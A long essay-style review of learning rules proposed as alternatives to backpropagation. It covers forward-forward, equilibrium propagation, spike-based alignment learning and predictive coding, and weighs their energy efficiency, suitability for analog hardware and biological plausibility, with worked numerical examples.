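The evidence from mouse cortex gives an engineer no reason to avoid feedback alignment. Someone who wants to replace backpropagation in machines judges a learning rule by the accuracy of the trained network and by the time, memory and energy that training takes. The last three depend on the device, so a claim about them has to name it. Resemblance to the brain doesn't matter in itself, but the brain is a reasonable place to look for ideas because it learns on roughly 20 watts.

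The case for replacing backpropagation is that it takes a lot of resources to run and that some machines can hardly run it at all. Few engineers complain about its accuracy.

### What backpropagation costs

Backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass to compute its weight changes, so the computer has to store each layer's activities until the backward pass reaches that layer. Spyra and Dzwinel (2025) point out in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* that this sets a minimum memory requirement, which grows with the depth and width of the network. Layers also have to wait for the error to come back, and adding processors does not remove this dependence.

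Moving data also uses a lot of energy. An ordinary computer stores most of the weights in memory chips but does the arithmetic in a processor. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, note that one access to off-chip memory can take orders of magnitude more energy than multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total. Training requires many of these accesses because every step involves all the weights, activities and gradients.

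On digital machines, engineers can reduce memory use by discarding some activities and recomputing them later, and reduce idle time by giving waiting processors other examples to work on. They have trained very large networks this way. The argument for replacing backpropagation is stronger for analog hardware, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Hinton, 2022) describes a simple way to run the forward pass on such hardware. If each activity is a voltage and each weight is the conductance of a component, the current through the component is their product, and currents that meet at a wire add up. The circuit can therefore multiply a layer's activities by its weights without fetching the weights from memory.

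The backward pass cancels much of this advantage. Storing the activities for it means converting voltages into digital numbers, and in existing designs the converters use most of the chip's area and power, according to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025). *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) describes another problem with grids of memristors, components whose adjustable resistance can store a weight. The forward and backward passes typically need different circuit configurations, and no two analog components are quite alike, so errors in the gradient build up as it passes back through the layers.

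Backpropagation also needs an exact description of the forward computation. If a component's real response differs from the one in the equations, the algorithm computes the gradient for the network in the equations instead of the one in the hardware. Backpropagation can instead be run on a digital twin, a software model of the device, to address this. But *Function regression using the forward forward training and inferring paradigm* (2025) objects that twins increase the energy used in training, and that many physical systems have no accurate twin. Trial and error needs no model of the device, but it scales poorly. A rule that could train imperfectly known hardware without a twin or trial and error would be valuable even if it were slower than backpropagation on an ordinary computer.

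### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton designed the forward-forward algorithm partly for such hardware. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real examples (positive data) and one on false examples (negative data), such as a picture of a 7 with the label 3. Each layer learns on its own to tell the two apart, so no error has to travel between layers.

A layer makes this distinction through its goodness, which in the basic version is the sum of its neurons' squared activities. Training raises the goodness for positive data and lowers it for negative data. If y_j is the activity of neuron j and θ is a threshold, the layer assigns the probability

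p = σ(Σ y_j² − θ)

to the data being positive, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Let x be the layer's input and ε the step size. For positive data, the weights into neuron j change by

Δw_j = 2ε(1 − p) y_j x,

and for negative data they change by

Δw_j = −2ε p y_j x.

Each weight change follows Hebb's rule, the product of the activities of the sending and receiving units, multiplied by one number for the whole layer. The sign and size of that number depend on how well the layer is doing.

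Suppose a layer has two neurons and a single input of 1, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The activities are then 0.6 and 0.8, and the goodness is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. With a threshold of 2, p is about 0.27. With a step size of 0.1, training on a positive example increases both weights by about 15 per cent and raises the goodness to 1.31, while training on a negative example reduces both by about 5 per cent and lowers the goodness to 0.90.

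The next layer could now separate positive from negative data just by checking whether the previous layer's activities were large, and would learn nothing new. To prevent this, the algorithm rescales each layer's activities to a fixed overall length before passing them on, so only their proportions get through. In the example, the next layer receives 0.6 and 0.8 both before and after the update. The rescaling also lets all the layers change at once, because an update in one layer does not alter what it sends to the next for that input.

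To classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST set, Hinton wrote the label into the first ten pixels of each image. The negative data had wrong labels. At test time, the network ran once with each of the ten possible labels and chose the one with the highest total goodness across all hidden layers except the first. A network with four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons misclassified 1.36 per cent of test images after 60 passes through the training data. Hinton reports that backpropagation on comparable networks typically reaches about 1.4 per cent after about 20 passes. Another version learned its hidden layers without labels, using hybrids of two digits as negative data, and had an error rate of 1.37 per cent.

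Forward-forward trailed backpropagation by more on CIFAR-10, which is harder than MNIST. Backpropagation's test error was 37 per cent with two hidden layers and 39 per cent with three, while versions of forward-forward had errors of 41 to 46 per cent. Hinton emphasises that the gap did not grow with the extra layer, but two depths are too few to establish a trend. The gap was far larger on the training images, where the error was 0 to 2 per cent for backpropagation and 20 to 33 per cent for forward-forward. Much of backpropagation's low training error came from memorisation, but forward-forward was also much slower to fit the data.

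Hinton thought the algorithm might be superior to backpropagation in two areas, as a model of learning in the cortex and as a way to use very low-power analog hardware. A component with an unknown response can sit between two layers without affecting the procedure, since each layer learns from whatever input reaches it. Hinton wrote that the algorithm is "unlikely to replace backpropagation for applications where power is not an issue", and he expected work on very large models to go on using backpropagation.

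### Mortal computation

The hope for analog hardware led Hinton to question a basic principle of computer design, the separation of software from hardware. This separation lets the same weights work on any copy of a digital computer. Hinton calls such knowledge immortal because it survives the loss of any one machine. But it requires precise components and enough power to make every transistor behave as a clean switch.

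In mortal computation, the manufacturer lets components vary in unknown ways, and each device learns weights that suit its own hardware. Those weights would be useless in another device and are lost when the device fails. But Hinton expects huge savings in energy and manufacturing cost, and suggests that this may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

The obvious drawback of mortal hardware is that a trained model can't be copied from one device to another. A company can now train a model once and install it on thousands of machines. With mortal hardware, each new device would have to learn from an old one by distillation, training to match the old device's outputs, including the probabilities given to wrong answers. Distillation transfers behaviour only approximately, and every device needs its own training run. Mortal computation therefore seems better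 suited to a sensor that must adapt to its surroundings than to a service that runs the same model for millions of users.

It also depends on a learning procedure that works in hardware whose details nobody knows, and Hinton left open whether forward-forward would scale to large networks.

### Forward-only learning on a GPU

Advocates usually support efficiency claims by counting arithmetic operations or estimating how much energy a future chip would use. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, for example, combines the forward-forward algorithm with neurons that switch on and off at random. It estimates that special hardware would cut energy use by one to two orders of magnitude, but its experiments ran in software.

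Spyra and Dzwinel directly measured the energy used in almost 1,000 training runs on four sets of small images. They sampled power five times a second on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI. Forward-forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation. Cascaded Forward, a related method that trains a separate predictor on each block of the network, used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much. Removing the backward pass evidently doesn't save energy by itself if the method then needs more work elsewhere.

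A third method, Mono-Forward, did better. It attaches a small classifier to each layer and trains the layers one after another, each to predict the right category on its own. It computes exact gradients within a layer but doesn't pass them between layers, so it never has to store the whole network's activities. Spyra and Dzwinel gave it at least as many passes through the data as backpropagation had used. On CIFAR-10, with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, it used 19.9 per cent less energy than backpropagation (4.32 watt-hours against 5.39) and 27.5 per cent less peak memory. Its accuracy was 61.4 per cent, against 62.5 per cent for backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, it used 12.5 per cent less energy, and the two accuracies were practically equal.

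This is good evidence that a more local rule can save energy on an ordinary chip, but it covers a narrow case. The saving came from lower power draw, not shorter runs, and the GPU was idle most of the time under both methods, with average utilisation of about 12 per cent for backpropagation and 6 per cent for Mono-Forward. Large-scale training keeps chips much busier, so the saving might not carry over. When each method trained until it stopped improving, Mono-Forward overtook backpropagation in accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100, but it needed about four times as many passes. Both were far below the roughly 90 per cent accuracy that backpropagation reaches on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks, which reuse small sets of weights across an image.

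### Equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, uses the physics of the network to send errors backwards, which forward-forward avoids. It applies to networks that settle, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Each state of the network has an energy, a mathematical quantity that need not be electrical energy, and the neurons' activities change in ways that reduce it until they reach an equilibrium. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, set out the procedure as follows.

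In the free phase, the network receives an input and settles without any information about the right answer. Its output neurons then hold its prediction. In the nudged phase, the input stays the same while a weak force pulls the output towards the target. Formally, the energy gains an extra term, β times the loss, where β is a small number. The whole network shifts slightly and settles again. Each connection between neurons i and j then changes by

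ΔW_ij = (η/β)(x_i^β x_j^β − x_i^0 x_j^0),

where the superscripts mark activities in the nudged and free phases. A connection grows stronger if the product of its two neurons' activities rose under the nudge, and weaker if it fell. As β approaches zero, these changes follow the exact gradient of the loss.

A small chain shows how the error reaches a hidden neuron. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.75, and a two-way connection of strength 0.5 joins the hidden neuron to the output. The hidden neuron settles at 0.75 plus half the output, and the output settles at half the hidden activity. In the free phase, the hidden activity is therefore 1 and the output is 0.5. If the target is 0 and β is 0.1, the nudge lowers the output to about 0.441. Because the connection runs both ways, this lowers the hidden activity to about 0.971.

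For the first connection, the product of activities has dropped from 1 to 0.971. Dividing the drop by β gives an estimated gradient of 0.29, compared with a true gradient of 0.33. For the second connection, the estimate is 0.72 and the true value is 0.83. Reducing β to 0.01 improves the estimates to 0.329 and 0.820, but it also makes the shifts in activity ten times smaller, and so harder for a noisy circuit to measure.

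Equilibrium propagation fits the NGRAD hypothesis, since it represents errors as differences in activity. Its known weakness as a theory of the brain is that the nudge travels back correctly only if each connection has the same strength in both directions. Some hardware has this symmetry naturally. A resistor, for example, conducts equally well both ways, so the circuit that computes the output can also carry the error. Kendall (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*, lists optical networks, resistor circuits and systems of masses and springs among the physical systems with this property. Engineers can therefore build the symmetry in, while neuroscientists have to explain where it comes from in the brain.

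The algorithm can also be accurate on fairly hard images. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybridizing Equilibrium Propagation with Ising Machines for Efficient Energy-Based Learning*, gave each neuron a kind of momentum, which helps the network get past shallow minima in the energy. Their five-layer convolutional network had a test error of 10.98 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 10.1 per cent for backpropagation in earlier work on a similar network. On MNIST, the figures were 0.40 and 0.42 per cent. Their method reached the same accuracy as ordinary equilibrium propagation about three times as fast. But they ran it on conventional processors, which had to simulate the settling step by step, so we don't yet know how much time or energy it would need on a physical device.

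### Circuits that train themselves

The most ambitious recent results for physical learning come from Pandey and colleagues at Berkeley. They studied networks of transistors that learn by a close relative of equilibrium propagation. Each transistor's gate voltage, which controls how easily current flows through it, serves as a weight. If the voltage drop across a transistor is v_F in the free state and v_C in the nudged state, its gate voltage changes by

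ΔV_G = −γ(v_C² − v_F²),

where γ sets the size of the step. A transistor can apply this rule using only the voltages at its own ends.

A circuit with 147 transistors correctly classified 69 of 71 test signals from a radar used to study the upper atmosphere. A circuit with 1,247 transistors classified small images of digits with 98.06 per cent accuracy, compared with about 96 per cent for linear classifiers. Adding realistic noise and differences between components reduced the digit circuit's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The largest circuit, with 13,664 transistors, learned to produce sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols. At one setting, every sentence it generated was grammatical, and 57 per cent of them did not appear in the training data.

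All these circuits were simulated, using a manufacturer's detailed model of a real transistor. The largest nonlinear circuit of this kind that anyone had built contained 32 transistors. The simulations are good evidence that the local rule tolerates imperfect components. But they barely test credit assignment in deep networks, where backpropagation is most useful, so they are weak evidence that the rule can replace it there. In the digit and language circuits, every transistor connects an input directly to an output, so there is no hidden layer. The radar circuit has five hidden nodes, but the transistors leading into them changed by an average of only 4.7 millivolts, while those next to the outputs changed by hundreds.

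Other physical systems raise similar doubts. Kendall trained a simulated network with several hidden layers of FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons, which are simple electrical models of cells that fire, and reached an MNIST error of 2.8 per cent. Hinton takes an error above 2 per cent on this version of the task as a sign that a method works much less well than backpropagation or needs better tuning. *Learning at the Speed of Physics* (2025) applies equilibrium propagation to oscillator Ising machines, which solve optimisation problems by letting coupled oscillators synchronise. It projects that full training on MNIST would take seconds to minutes on such a machine, compared with about 40 hours in simulation. The rule worked with only 10 bits of precision in the weights, which makes the projection more credible, but nobody had yet timed such a run on a chip.

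Producing the free and nudged states is also a practical problem. Existing transistor circuits use two supposedly identical copies of the network, one for each state, which doubles the hardware and introduces errors wherever the copies differ. *How to Train Your Resistive Network* (Lin, Desai et al., 2026) proposes an algorithm that needs no second copy and tests it on simulated resistor networks. The paper describes the general problem of training analog systems with local information as still unsolved.

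### Spike-based Alignment Learning

Many neuromorphic chips, which work somewhat like neurons and often keep memory and computation in one place, communicate by spikes along one-way connections. Their physics does not automatically make the connections in opposite directions symmetric, so they share the brain's weight transport problem. In September 2026, a team led by the University of Bern published a possible solution, Spike-based Alignment Learning (SAL), in *Nature Communications*. An earlier preprint, *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* (Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues, 2025), had described it.

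SAL relies on random variation in the timing of spikes. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and the connection from A to B is the stronger one. B then tends to fire sooner after A than A does after B. The spikes of both neurons are available at both synapses, so the imbalance can be detected at each synapse without a signal from the other. Under SAL, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron, and strengthens when the order is reversed. This is the opposite of the usual form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. At the stronger synapse, the sending neuron more often fires just before the receiving one, so that synapse weakens while the other strengthens, until they match. If the rule applies only to the feedback synapse, its strength moves towards that of the forward one.

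The Kolen-Pollack method relies on both weights changing identically, which mismatched components cannot guarantee. Gierlich and colleagues compared the methods in small spiking networks whose synapses responded unequally to the same signals. SAL kept the weights aligned, while Kolen-Pollack made learning worse than it was with no alignment.

They then tested SAL on a five-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10 it reached 79.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.8 for backpropagation, 78.7 for Kolen-Pollack and 69.5 for feedback alignment. SAL closed about 70 per cent of the gap between fixed random feedback and backpropagation. It aligned only the last three layers, so it could not have closed the gap completely. Backpropagation was more accurate than SAL on all three image sets. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks*, a summary from a European neuroscience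 research network, says that SAL matched existing approaches, which is true of other ways of aligning weights but not of backpropagation.

The experiment tested only one part of a complete learning system. A simulated spiking network used SAL to learn the feedback weights, while a separate, ordinary network learned the forward weights by gradient descent, and a computer copied weights between the two. The experiment used no neuromorphic chip, so there are no energy figures. In the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), group leader Mihai Petrovici says, "Our goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers". He wants to understand learning from local information and use that understanding to design faster, more efficient machines, so the group aims to replace the hardware as much as the algorithm.

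### The hardware lottery

In *What most people call Predictive Coding isn't actually Predictive Coding*, Goemaere (2026) argues that even if future hardware would have every advantage claimed for it, there is reason to doubt that anyone will build it. Goemaere spent two years working on predictive coding, a brain-inspired rule that is very slow to simulate, and thinks brains and GPUs differ so much that an algorithm well suited to one will almost certainly suit the other badly. A brain has vast numbers of units that all act at once, without a central clock, and communicate mainly with their neighbours. A GPU is fast at large, synchronised blocks of arithmetic and has to imitate the brain's kind of activity in many small steps.

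Goemaere concedes that on brain-like hardware such a rule might easily outperform standard deep learning on GPUs, but asks, "who wants to build expensive custom hardware for an algorithm no one uses?" The algorithm runs badly on existing hardware, so nobody uses it, and without users nobody has a commercial reason to build better hardware.

Hardware advocates use the same facts to defend their rules. *Lagrangian-based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) attributes the dominance of backpropagation to a "hardware lottery", computer scientist Sara Hooker's term for algorithms succeeding because they suit the available hardware. On this account, a poor result on a GPU is weak evidence of how a rule would perform on other hardware. The paper also cites a projection that resistor networks could cut energy use by four orders of magnitude.

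Some advocates also argue that the hardware could build on existing technology. Companies and laboratories already build oscillator Ising machines for optimisation problems, and *Learning at the Speed of Physics* argues that these could run equilibrium propagation without major changes. Pandey and colleagues stress that their circuits are compatible with ordinary chip manufacturing. Many neuromorphic chips already support learning from spike timing, which Gierlich and colleagues hope will make SAL easy to adopt. Both groups also suggest modest first uses, such as sensors that already handle analog signals and wearable devices that must adapt as their parts age.

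These replies weaken Goemaere's argument about supply more than the one about demand. Existing chips may lower the cost of trying a new rule, but customers still need a task on which it beats a digital processor, and digital processors keep improving. The lottery argument also has a limit, because a rule's failure on GPUs is no evidence that it would succeed on other hardware. A sensor that learned on its own circuitry, with its control electronics included in the energy measurement, would be much more persuasive than another projection.

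## The case that a good rule must satisfy both aims

Some researchers think that a rule meant to explain how brains learn should work on the tasks brains learn, so neuroscientists should not excuse a rule that classifies images badly. If they are right, a rule's performance is evidence about biology, and a rule that explains the brain should also interest engineers, including those who do not care about biological plausibility.

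### The argument for behavioural realism

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of realism. A rule has physiological realism if it fits what we know about neurons, and behavioural realism if it can learn tasks as hard as those people learn. They want a theory of the brain to have both, a stricter demand than Bredenberg and Savin's requirement of scalability.

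People learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolution, such as reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection has had little chance to build a circuit for reading. Bartunov and colleagues infer from this that the brain has a powerful, general-purpose way of learning. A rule too weak to learn such tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation of how people learn.

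The starting point is hard to dispute, but it implies only that the brain's learning rules must be powerful in combination. People might read using several specialised mechanisms, and the inventors of writing may have chosen shapes that the visual system already handled well. But people also learn to drive, do algebra and play the violin, and some general ability seems more likely than a lucky fit for each. That ability could still come from several rules working together, including weak ones.

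Bartunov and colleagues anticipate the objection that poor scores on machine-learning tests are a "red herring". A brain has many adaptations that a simple model lacks, including several kinds of plasticity and whatever evolution built in before birth. A model may fail because it lacks one of these, so its failure doesn't necessarily count against its learning rule.

They reply that adding such adaptations is unlikely to teach us much about the brain if a weak learning rule still limits the model. If a rule does well even in a plain artificial network, we at least know that the rule is not the limiting factor. They want separate evidence on whether a rule is powerful enough, how biological constraints affect a network, and which other adaptations are necessary.

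The reply is convincing about success but only partly convincing about failure. Its best support is that if backpropagation learns a task in a plain network and a local rule fails in the same network, the missing adaptations can't be the whole reason, because backpropagation didn't have them either. But a local rule might depend on those adaptations more than backpropagation does. Bartunov and colleagues found that all their local rules did much worse than backpropagation on the hardest images they tried, but they accept that other adaptations may explain the gap. A bad score is therefore a reason to doubt a rule, and a stronger reason if the rule keeps failing as researchers add more of what brains have.

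Behavioural realism gives neuroscientists a reason to care about performance, but it gives engineers no reason to care about physiology, since a rule could train machines very well without resembling anything in a brain. Someone who thinks a good rule must serve both aims must also claim that the brain's way of learning is better than backpropagation at something engineers want.

### Settling before learning

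In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose that the brain learns by prospective configuration, in which neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time. They argue that this principle both explains data from people and animals and learns better than backpropagation in the conditions animals face.

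Their main example is predictive coding, a theory in which neurons settle so as to reduce local prediction errors, after which connections change. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors. For the two-weight chain, with input x, hidden activity h and target t, the energy is

E = ½(h − w1·x)² + ½(t − w2·h)².

During training, the input stays at x and the output stays at t, while h is free to move. It moves in the direction that lowers the energy, in steps of

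Δh = γ[−(h − w1·x) + w2(t − w2·h)],

where γ is the size of the step. The first term pulls the hidden neuron towards what the input predicts, and the second pulls it towards an activity that would give the right output.

With the same numbers as before (x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and t = 0), the hidden activity starts at 0.5. If γ is 0.1, the activity moves to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.15, halving its distance from 0.1 each time. At 0.1 the two pulls balance, and the energy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 before any weight has changed.

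The weights then change by

Δw1 = η(h − w1·x)x and Δw2 = η(t − w2·h)h.

Each change is a prediction error times the sending neuron's activity, so it is local if the circuit has neurons, or parts of neurons, that represent the errors. The two errors are now −0.4 and −0.2. With a step size of 0.1, w1 changes by −0.04 and w2 by −0.002.

Backpropagation reverses the order of events. It first changes w1 by −0.2 and w2 by −0.05, and these changes then alter the hidden activity.

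*Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2022 preprint) measures this difference. It compares the direction a layer's activity moves when the target appears with the direction it has moved after learning, once the target is gone. A rule counts as prospective if the two directions agree on average across layers. They agree in the chain, because the hidden activity drops from 0.5 to 0.1 when the target appears and, after learning, starts the next trial at 0.46. The measure is zero for backpropagation because the target doesn't move the hidden activity.

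*A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022) shows that in linear networks the settled activity is a compromise between the forward pass and target propagation. In our example, the forward pass gives the hidden neuron an activity of 0.5, while target propagation would set it to 0, which produces exactly the right output. The settled value of 0.1 is an average of the two, with four times as much weight on the second because w2² is 4. Changing how much each error counts shifts the balance. The weight changes approach those of backpropagation when feedback hardly moves the activity, and those of target propagation when feedback dominates. Max and colleagues built a similar adjustment into their model of cortex, which can learn in either way depending on how strongly errors affect neurons' activity.

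Prospective configuration only works if feedback alters activity, so it avoids what is probably the most damaging objection to backpropagation as a literal model. It still needs feedback connections that match the forward ones, because w2 appears in the formula for Δh, but Song and colleagues point out that the match could develop as it does in Kolen and Pollack's method.

### Why settling might help

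The chain gives no reason to prefer either rule. After one step of size 0.1, the output is 0.919 under prospective configuration and 0.585 under backpropagation, but this difference only reflects the size of the changes. Backpropagation would reach the target in one step with a step size of 0.25, and prospective configuration with a step size of 1.25. A fair comparison requires choosing a step size for each rule, and Song and colleagues tuned the two separately throughout.

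An advantage can appear when a network has more than one output. Song and colleagues describe a bear that has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell. Their model has one input neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron and two output neurons, with every weight equal to 1 and a step size of 0.2.

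Both outputs start at 1, and the targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation sends the sound error back to the hidden neuron and reduces both the input weight and the sound weight to 0.8. It leaves the smell weight unchanged because the smell output was correct. But both outputs depend on the hidden neuron, so on the next trial sound falls to 0.64 and smell falls to 0.8, away from its target.

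Under prospective configuration, the hidden neuron first settles at two-thirds. At that activity the smell prediction would be too low, an error that doesn't arise in backpropagation. The smell weight rises to about 1.04 to compensate, while the input weight falls to about 0.93 and the sound weight to about 0.91. On the next trial, sound is about 0.85 and smell about 0.97. The correction to sound is smaller than under backpropagation, but relative to the size of the correction, the damage to smell is less than a third as large.

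Song and colleagues call this kind of damage interference. They measure it by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the direction the outputs should move and the direction learning moves them. A value of 1 means the outputs move directly toward the target. In the bear's network, the first learning step has an alignment of about 0.87 under backpropagation and 0.99 under prospective configuration. Backpropagation eventually returns the smell output to 1, but the bear may have to decide whether to fish before then.

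Backpropagation follows the gradient, which gives the steepest descent in weight space but usually not the straightest path for the outputs. It also calculates each weight's change as if the other weights would stay fixed. In simulations of random linear networks with 64 neurons per layer, alignment fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under prospective configuration.

That advantage depends on the network's initial weights. Song and colleagues report in the preprint that if these weights are orthogonal, a common choice that keeps signals the same size from layer to layer, both rules have perfect alignment in linear networks. Engineers can therefore remove at least some of the interference without changing the learning rule.

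### Experiments on learning tasks

Song and colleagues compared the rules in situations closer to an animal's life than standard machine training is. Most of these tests used FashionMNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten categories, and networks with only 32 neurons in each hidden layer. They ran each of these tests with ten random starting points.

In online learning, the network changes its weights after each example, as an animal must. Engineers normally average the changes over a batch of examples, which smooths out erratic updates. Backpropagation depended heavily on this averaging. Prospective configuration depended on it much less, so it learned faster than backpropagation with small batches and reached a lower final error when trained on one example at a time.

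The continual learning experiment split the ten categories into two tasks of five that shared the same five output neurons. Training switched between the tasks every four updates, for 84 updates in all. Prospective configuration forgot less of the task it was not practising and relearned it better. Its advantage was especially large in a test of changing environments, where the meanings of five of the ten outputs were shuffled every 64 passes through the data. It also did better with few training examples and on three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

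In a 15-layer network trained on only 60 images per category, error fell faster under prospective configuration than under backpropagation, and the gap grew with depth. Prospective configuration also did better on a harder task, training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but there the weights changed at each of 16 settling steps instead of after settling. Song and colleagues made backpropagation update its weights 16 times per batch too, to keep the number of updates equal. This control is reasonable, but engineers don't usually train networks that way, so the result is weak evidence of how prospective configuration compares with backpropagation at its best.

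Song and colleagues also explain that they chose small networks because much larger ones exceed 95 per cent accuracy on FashionMNIST whichever rule trains them, so a difference between the rules would not show. An engineer who can use a larger network may therefore gain nothing from the new rule on this task.

The comparisons also count examples or weight updates, not computation. Settling typically took about 60 steps per update, and up to 128, while backpropagation needs one backward pass. Counting experiences makes sense for an animal, which may get few chances to learn where the salmon are, but on a GPU every settling step adds computing time. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that analog hardware could make settling fast. Three of them own shares in Fractile, a company that designs AI chips, so they have an interest in the engineering aim as well as the scientific one.

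Bartunov and colleagues argue that any settling process will probably be too slow for a brain that has to act in real time. Song and colleagues assume for simplicity that neurons settle while the stimulus is still present. They add that the weights could change during settling, so that learning would begin like backpropagation and become prospective as the activity converged. This makes the theory more flexible, but a brain that never had time to settle would benefit less from prospective learning.

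### Fits to human and animal data

Song and colleagues then argue that if prospective configuration learns better in the conditions animals face, evolution may have favoured it. This is a reason to look for the rule in brains, but it is fairly weak evidence that brains use it, because whether a circuit evolves also depends on the resources it needs, and backpropagation is only one possible rival. The rule's fits to behaviour and brain activity are more direct evidence.

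In the first experiment, 24 people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period without force, the participants felt the "blue" force with a red background. They then behaved differently on the next blue trial, as if the force had reminded them of the blue context and they had learned something about it.

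The model had one hidden neuron for each context. Under backpropagation, the neuron for the blue background is inactive when the background is red, so its outgoing connections can't change. Under prospective configuration, the force partly activates that neuron through the connection built during training, so its outgoing connections can change. Prospective configuration reproduced the pattern across the four combinations of background and force, and backpropagation did not. A larger network without the hand-built wiring gave the same result.

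In the second experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to give a reward, and the better option changed from time to time. Brain scans measured a signal in the medial prefrontal cortex that tracks expected reward. The signal rose when people lost and then switched, which suggests that a loss on one option had raised their estimate of the other. A network with one hidden neuron representing which option was better could reproduce this under prospective configuration, because a loss pushed that neuron towards the opposite state before any weight changed.

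In the preprint, Song and colleagues give more detail on a third case, an older experiment with rats. The rats learned to fear a noise and a light that were presented together with a shock. Some of them then saw the light without the noise or the shock until they stopped fearing it. Those rats became more afraid of the noise, although they hadn't heard it in the meantime.

The rule's explanation is easiest to follow if each stimulus has its own hidden neuron. When the light comes without a shock, the prediction of a shock is too high, and settling pushes both hidden neurons down. The noise neuron was at zero, so its activity becomes negative. The error is also negative, so their product is positive and the noise neuron's connection to fear grows stronger. Under backpropagation, the noise neuron stays at zero and its connection doesn't change. A real circuit would need a way to represent this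 negative activity, as it would for signed errors.

These fits are impressive for such simple networks, but each involves very few data points. For the rats, the model had to match the average fear of three groups, and Song and colleagues fitted two constants to convert its output into the percentage of rats freezing. For the stick experiment, they matched four averages by choosing from 75 combinations of settings and fitting one scaling factor. The comparison with backpropagation still has some value, because backpropagation had the same freedom and failed to match the data.

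The model that failed, however, was a plain network whose hidden neurons don't respond to feedback until the next trial. Earlier models had already explained some of these data. In those models, the brain first infers a hidden state of the world, such as the current context, and then learns about that state. The data therefore support inference before learning, but they don't show that the brain does this through prospective configuration, though prospective configuration does offer a simple circuit that could do it.

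### Results since 2024

Later work supports parts of the case but narrows the advantage for machines. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) tested networks that rehearse old tasks by generating imitations of earlier examples. With predictive coding, the networks retained earlier tasks 15.3 per cent better on average than with backpropagation, but they used more computation per example. This agrees with the claim about forgetting but does not replicate the original experiment, because replay is a different set-up.

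The theoretical analysis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) confirms the intuition that settling can help learning and identifies where it should help most. Near the point where all weights are zero, the loss is far from its minimum but almost flat, so learning with backpropagation can stall. Predictive coding should escape faster. Wide networks normally start further from that point, so the advantage should be greatest in deep, narrow networks, such as the 15-layer network in the original experiments, which had 64 neurons in each hidden layer. The analysis concludes that backpropagation will probably learn at least as fast as predictive coding in deep, wide residual networks (a standard modern design in which each block adds its output to its input) if the optimiser adapts its step sizes.

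In theory, predictive coding need not find worse solutions than backpropagation. Millidge and colleagues offer a proof that it converges to critical points of backpropagation's loss, where the gradient is zero, and conclude that it can generalise equally well. The proof does not establish this conclusion, because a loss can have many critical points, some of them poor, and two networks with the same training loss may perform differently on new examples.

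Experiments with deep networks have been less encouraging. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) notes that deep predictive coding models are less accurate than the same models trained with backpropagation, and links the gap to an imbalance in energy between layers. In the later layers, settling also moves the predictions too far from where they started, which makes the weight changes less useful. Two corrections brought deep models close to backpropagation on image classification, but the cause of the imbalance remained unclear. By the standard of behavioural realism, these results matter more than the early successes on small networks, because people learn tasks much harder than classifying pictures of clothes.

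## What performance on hard tasks shows about the brain

People learn hard tasks, so a rule that cannot learn them looks like a poor theory of the brain. Bartunov and colleagues made this case for behavioural realism in 2018, when researchers had rarely tested biologically motivated rules rigorously on anything harder than handwritten digits. They tested several of these rules on harder images, and much of the later work on scaling responds to their results.

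### The 2018 scaling study

Engineers usually process images with convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image. A brain would struggle to do this because many separate synapses would have to keep exactly the same strength. Bartunov and colleagues instead used locally connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image, as neurons in the visual cortex do, but has its own weights.

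If the set-up favoured any rule, it favoured target propagation, because Bartunov and colleagues picked network designs by hand to suit difference target propagation and then used the same designs for the other rules. For each rule, they tried 60 random combinations of settings, such as the step size, and reported the lowest error reached within 500 passes through the training data.

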